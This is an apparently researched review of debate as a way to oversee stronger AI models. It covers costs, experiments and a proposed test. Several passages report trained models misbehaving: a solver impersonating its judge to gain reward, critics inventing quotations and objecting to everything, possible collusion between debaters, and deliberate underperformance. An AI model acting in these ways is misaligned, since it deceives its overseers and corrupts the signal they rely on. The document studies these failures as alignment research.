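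But training a model on survey data doesn't always make its simulated answers match people's. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model without this training gave answers that differed detectably from people's on 20 of 22 survey questions. Two models trained on earlier survey data came closer to the real spread of answers, but one still differed detectably on 21 questions and the other on all 22.

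For now, debaters are most likely to predict people well on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so designers have another reason to word questions so that people agree on the answers. However, people can agree and still be wrong. If nearly every lawyer misses the same trap, a debater that predicts lawyers well can discover this and exploit it.

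## What trained debaters have shown on real tasks

Experiments with language models have begun to show what real debaters learn, although most of them use much freer debates than the theorems do.

### Training and use in the 2023 scheme

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 training a pretrained model to win debates against itself. Human raters answer only the judge's queries, so the amount of human work needed for training doesn't depend on the length of the debaters' arguments.

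If lawyers always agree, the transcript debate needs at most one answer from a lawyer per debate. Training on 10,000 practice contracts then takes at most 10,000 answers, which cost about $417,000 at five minutes each and $500 an hour. Having lawyers judge every clause of those contracts would take 100 million answers and cost about $4.2 billion. If lawyers disagree, one dispute takes about 77,000 answers for K = 1, even with the tighter constants, and 10,000 disputes would cost about $32 billion, more than any developer could spend on human raters.

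Once the system is in use, no rater takes part, and the user trusts A's output unless B objects. This works only if B stays silent when A's work is sound, but the game gives B no reason to. When A is honest and its claim is true, B loses whether it objects or not. If raters sometimes make mistakes, objecting gives B a small chance of winning, so a well-trained B may object to everything.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The critic often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

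One remedy would be to let B pass and to penalize it for failed objections. If the penalty were a tenth of the reward for a successful objection, B would do best to object only when it had more than about a 9% chance of being right. Kenton and colleagues tried a related change, allowing draws, in preliminary runs, but it did no better than training without a critic.

The critic's habit matters less in their scheme, because they discard the critic after training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only A's first answer. B, the critic, may even lie during training, as long as the pressure it puts on A makes A's first answers correct. They also replace the human raters with a language model, because people are too slow to judge attempts that run to millions of tokens. People instead write the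 rules of the debate and audit the results.

### What training has to supply

The theorems leave four things to training:

- Self-play has to settle on honest play, or on something that reaches the same verdicts, instead of going round in cycles or stopping at a strategy that fools the judge.
- The debaters have to try good moves often enough for training to reward them. If B never names a false entry in any practice debate, no win will ever teach it to.
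- Both debaters have to play to win. If B would rather help A than beat it, B can let A's errors pass.
- B has to recognise a flaw when there is one. In doubly efficient debate, this means running M accurately and predicting people's answers.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on similar assumptions. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the safety case needs a reward signal that developers can trust. It also needs assumptions about obfuscated arguments, convergence (training reaches an equilibrium) and exploration (the debaters try enough strategies on the way).

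Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win. Two systems that were already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with a model that isn't misaligned enough to collude, and to train it in a way that gives it no incentive to collude.

### Whether a debate helps the judge

Many early experiments hid evidence from the judge. Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see the passage a question was about. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the same year, Kenton and others gave weak judges problems in mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden, and found that debate had little or no effect. The experiments with hidden passages mainly tested whether debaters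 bring evidence to a judge's attention, which the rules of the transcript debate already ensure.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests when a critic is useful to a judge that can see everything. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

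The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
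| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it had almost no such advantage, and the judges often summarised its opinion instead of checking it. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

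These results are evidence about whether B can spot flaws that the judge would miss. Five pairings are too few to separate this skill from the models' general ability, but a developer could measure the critic's advantage before relying on a debate. The rules of the transcript debate address the other difficulty by requiring the judge to check whichever entry B names.

Engels and others (2025) had weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate, the party game Mafia and one about backdoors in code, and measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that, at a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that success rates fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Doubly efficient debate is meant to avoid this decline.

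People can also benefit from a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgements from 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew, such as organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser that might argue for either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain.

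Language-model judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not significantly. Pooling people's judgements helped more, with weighted voting raising their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more language-model judges brought no significant gain.

After the debates, more than 40% of individual judges were still wrong, so their verdicts would be a weak training signal. But these judges had to weigh two cases on an unfamiliar subject, whereas a rater in the transcript debate answers one narrow question, such as whether a clause is acceptable. The study tests whether people can find the truth in a short exchange of arguments, so it doesn't show how reliably they answer narrow questions.

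Cooperation can work better than debate when both models are trying to help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on expert-level questions on which they disagreed. A weaker judge was right 49.2% of the time when the models had to defend their first answers, about the same as guessing between the two answers, and 62.1% of the time when they could look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, while the theorems about debate are meant for cases where one model does neither.

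### Training against a weaker judge

None of those experiments trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that self-play training raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not produce this gain. The debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions, and the researchers assigned them the wrong answer half the time. The experiment tests whether training makes debates more informative, but not whether a debater that can choose its answer learns to choose the true one.

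Kenton and colleagues let A choose its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. A writes a solution, B criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether A's final answer is correct. A's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and B's is the share against A. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

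Without B, A learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or B, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With B, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and A stopped impersonating anyone.

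A's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with B and 72.6% without. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point difference is small, and the paper treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates its certainty, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The more useful finding is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

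This success depended on restraining B. In preliminary runs with no length limit, B won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, and A's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. Even then, B used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. With a weaker judge, it often invented quotations from A's solution. Kenton and colleagues mention that in another group's 2026 runs, A's accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

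The transcript debate limits B far more strictly, since B can only point to one entry and so can't write in capitals or invent quotations. A can still write persuasively in the entry the judge reads, and B can't answer it.

Letting A reply helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then stayed more reliable in debates with a rebuttal than in debates without one, and A became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

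The same experiment gives some evidence on whether training stabilizes. Kenton and colleagues matched A and B against slightly earlier and later versions of each other and saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, but A levelled off below the accuracy it reached with true answers, and it is unclear why.

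B learned to label a fixed model's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so correctly. It improved only slowly when the reward was for bringing the judge to the right verdict, so recognising errors does not seem to have been its main difficulty. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or its verdict too hard to change. In doubly efficient debate, B doesn't have to change anyone's opinion of the whole solution, but the judge still has to assess the disputed entry correctly.

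Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and then favoured those that did best with the judge. Selecting solutions only for the judge's approval lowered their accuracy on the programming problems, but adding a critic prevented this. It made no significant difference to select the most effective critiques as well.

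That result suggests that an untrained critic might be enough, but in preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Those runs are probably the better guide, because training can teach A a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, which selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't do. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation of its method.

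Developers already use critics in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning. Li and colleagues describe a debate-like method by Shao and others (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. The second critic could discourage the false alarms that B learned to raise in the DeepMind experiment. The method shows that training with critics is practical at scale for proofs, but correctness depends much less on people's opinions in a proof than in a contract.

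### Debaters that hold back and debaters that do not learn

To test whether debaters play to win, Kenton and colleagues told A to give wrong answers. In some runs, they also told B to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Training overrode A's instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. With a weakened judge, B kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts became less accurate, but A still learned to solve the problems. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because they did not use a model that had learned to misbehave in earlier training. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the improvement of models that were deliberately underperforming.

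The experiment closest to the formal theory tested prover-estimator debate, in which B assigns probabilities to A's sub-claims. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play it on questions about long passages. B's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the smallest model, and training hardly changed A. A's sub-claims were often barely related to the claims they were supposed to support.

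Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not fit well with this kind of training, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence can't distinguish a poor fit from insufficient scale, because even their largest model was small and trained for only 120 iterations. The debaters learned almost nothing, so the experiments can't show where the incentives would eventually lead. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments.

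### Why judge accuracy does not test the theorems

No published experiment seems to have tested the doubly efficient protocols, compared the computation that honest and dishonest debaters need, or measured how the number of questions to people changes as arguments get longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experiments had mainly used language models as both debaters and judges. The experiments that Li and colleagues list in October 2026 don't include a test of the protocols. The limits on reading that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in February 2026 come from proofs, not measurements of real debates.

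Most existing experiments measure how often a judge picks the right answer after a free-form debate. The parties have not agreed on a procedure M, and A does not write out a transcript. The judge reads all the arguments and chooses the side that seems right. The theorems don't cover this kind of debate, so they would still hold even if debate had made every judge in these experiments less accurate.

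A gain in accuracy doesn't confirm the theorems either. A critic may help because it knows more than the judge, and the same judge might still believe a more skilful liar. The theorems concern the worst opponent an honest debater could face, and an experiment may not include that opponent.

The DeepMind experiment also defines success differently from a transcript debate, because its judge decides only whether the final answer is correct. If A makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right answer, A should win in the experiment but would lose a transcript debate about the same calculation when B names one of the errors.

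Kenton and colleagues point out that their rule makes the judge's task harder, because a judge who finds a mistake in A's working still has to solve the problem to know whether the final answer is wrong. Under the transcript rules, finding the mistake settles the debate. Free-form experiments may therefore underestimate how well a weak judge would do with only one step to check.

### An experiment that would test them

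An experiment could test whether real debaters meet the proof's assumptions and achieve the predicted savings. It would need a task with a fixed M whose verdict the experimenters already know. They could build contracts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 clauses, using only clauses that every member of a panel of lawyers accepts, and then replace one clause in half of the contracts with one that the whole panel rejects. A would record and justify an answer for every clause, B would name one of those answers, and the judge would ask another lawyer about that clause.

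To test the guarantee itself, experimenters would have one side follow the honest strategy exactly, using a model's predictions of the lawyers' answers. They would train the other side to beat it, using more and more computation. If the honest side's predictions are accurate, its win rate should not fall as the opponent's computation grows. A falling rate would mean that stronger opponents were learning to exploit its wrong predictions.

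The effect of prediction errors can be calculated in advance. Suppose an honest A predicts the lawyers correctly on 99.99% of clauses, and its errors are independent. It will make no mistakes on 99% of the 100-clause contracts, 90% of the 1,000-clause contracts and 37% of the 10,000-clause contracts. Against a B that finds every mistake, these would also be A's win rates on sound contracts. Lower rates would point to another problem, such as lawyers who disagree with the panel.

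The experimenters would also record the honest side's computation and the number of questions put to lawyers. As the contracts get longer, the computation should grow roughly in proportion, and the number of questions should stay at one or fewer per debate. For comparison, the experimenters could run free-form debates about the same contracts, and random checks that use the same number of lawyers' answers.

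Self-play would then show whether training produces the honest strategy. The experimenters could occasionally give B a transcript with one false entry and measure how often B names it. They could also give B transcripts without errors and let it pass, to measure how often it raises a false alarm and so whether users could rely on its silence. To test for collusion, they could put the same false entry in a transcript by B's own copy and in one by an unrelated model. If B plays to win, it should name the entry equally often in both.

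The protocol for noisy judgement would cost too much to test with people, but software could replace the lawyers and answer "yes" with probabilities that the experimenters choose. Simulating 1,000 debates with 77,000 answers each takes 77 million random draws, which an ordinary computer can make quickly. The experimenters could vary K and the debaters' prediction errors to find when the honest side's win rate falls below 60%. The win rate measured over 1,000 debates would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the true one.

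The version with consistent judgement is cheap enough to run with real lawyers. Most of the money would go on establishing the truth in advance. Having three lawyers check each of 10,000 clauses would give 30,000 answers and cost about $1.25 million. Judging 1,000 debates would then take at most 1,000 answers, which would cost about $42,000.
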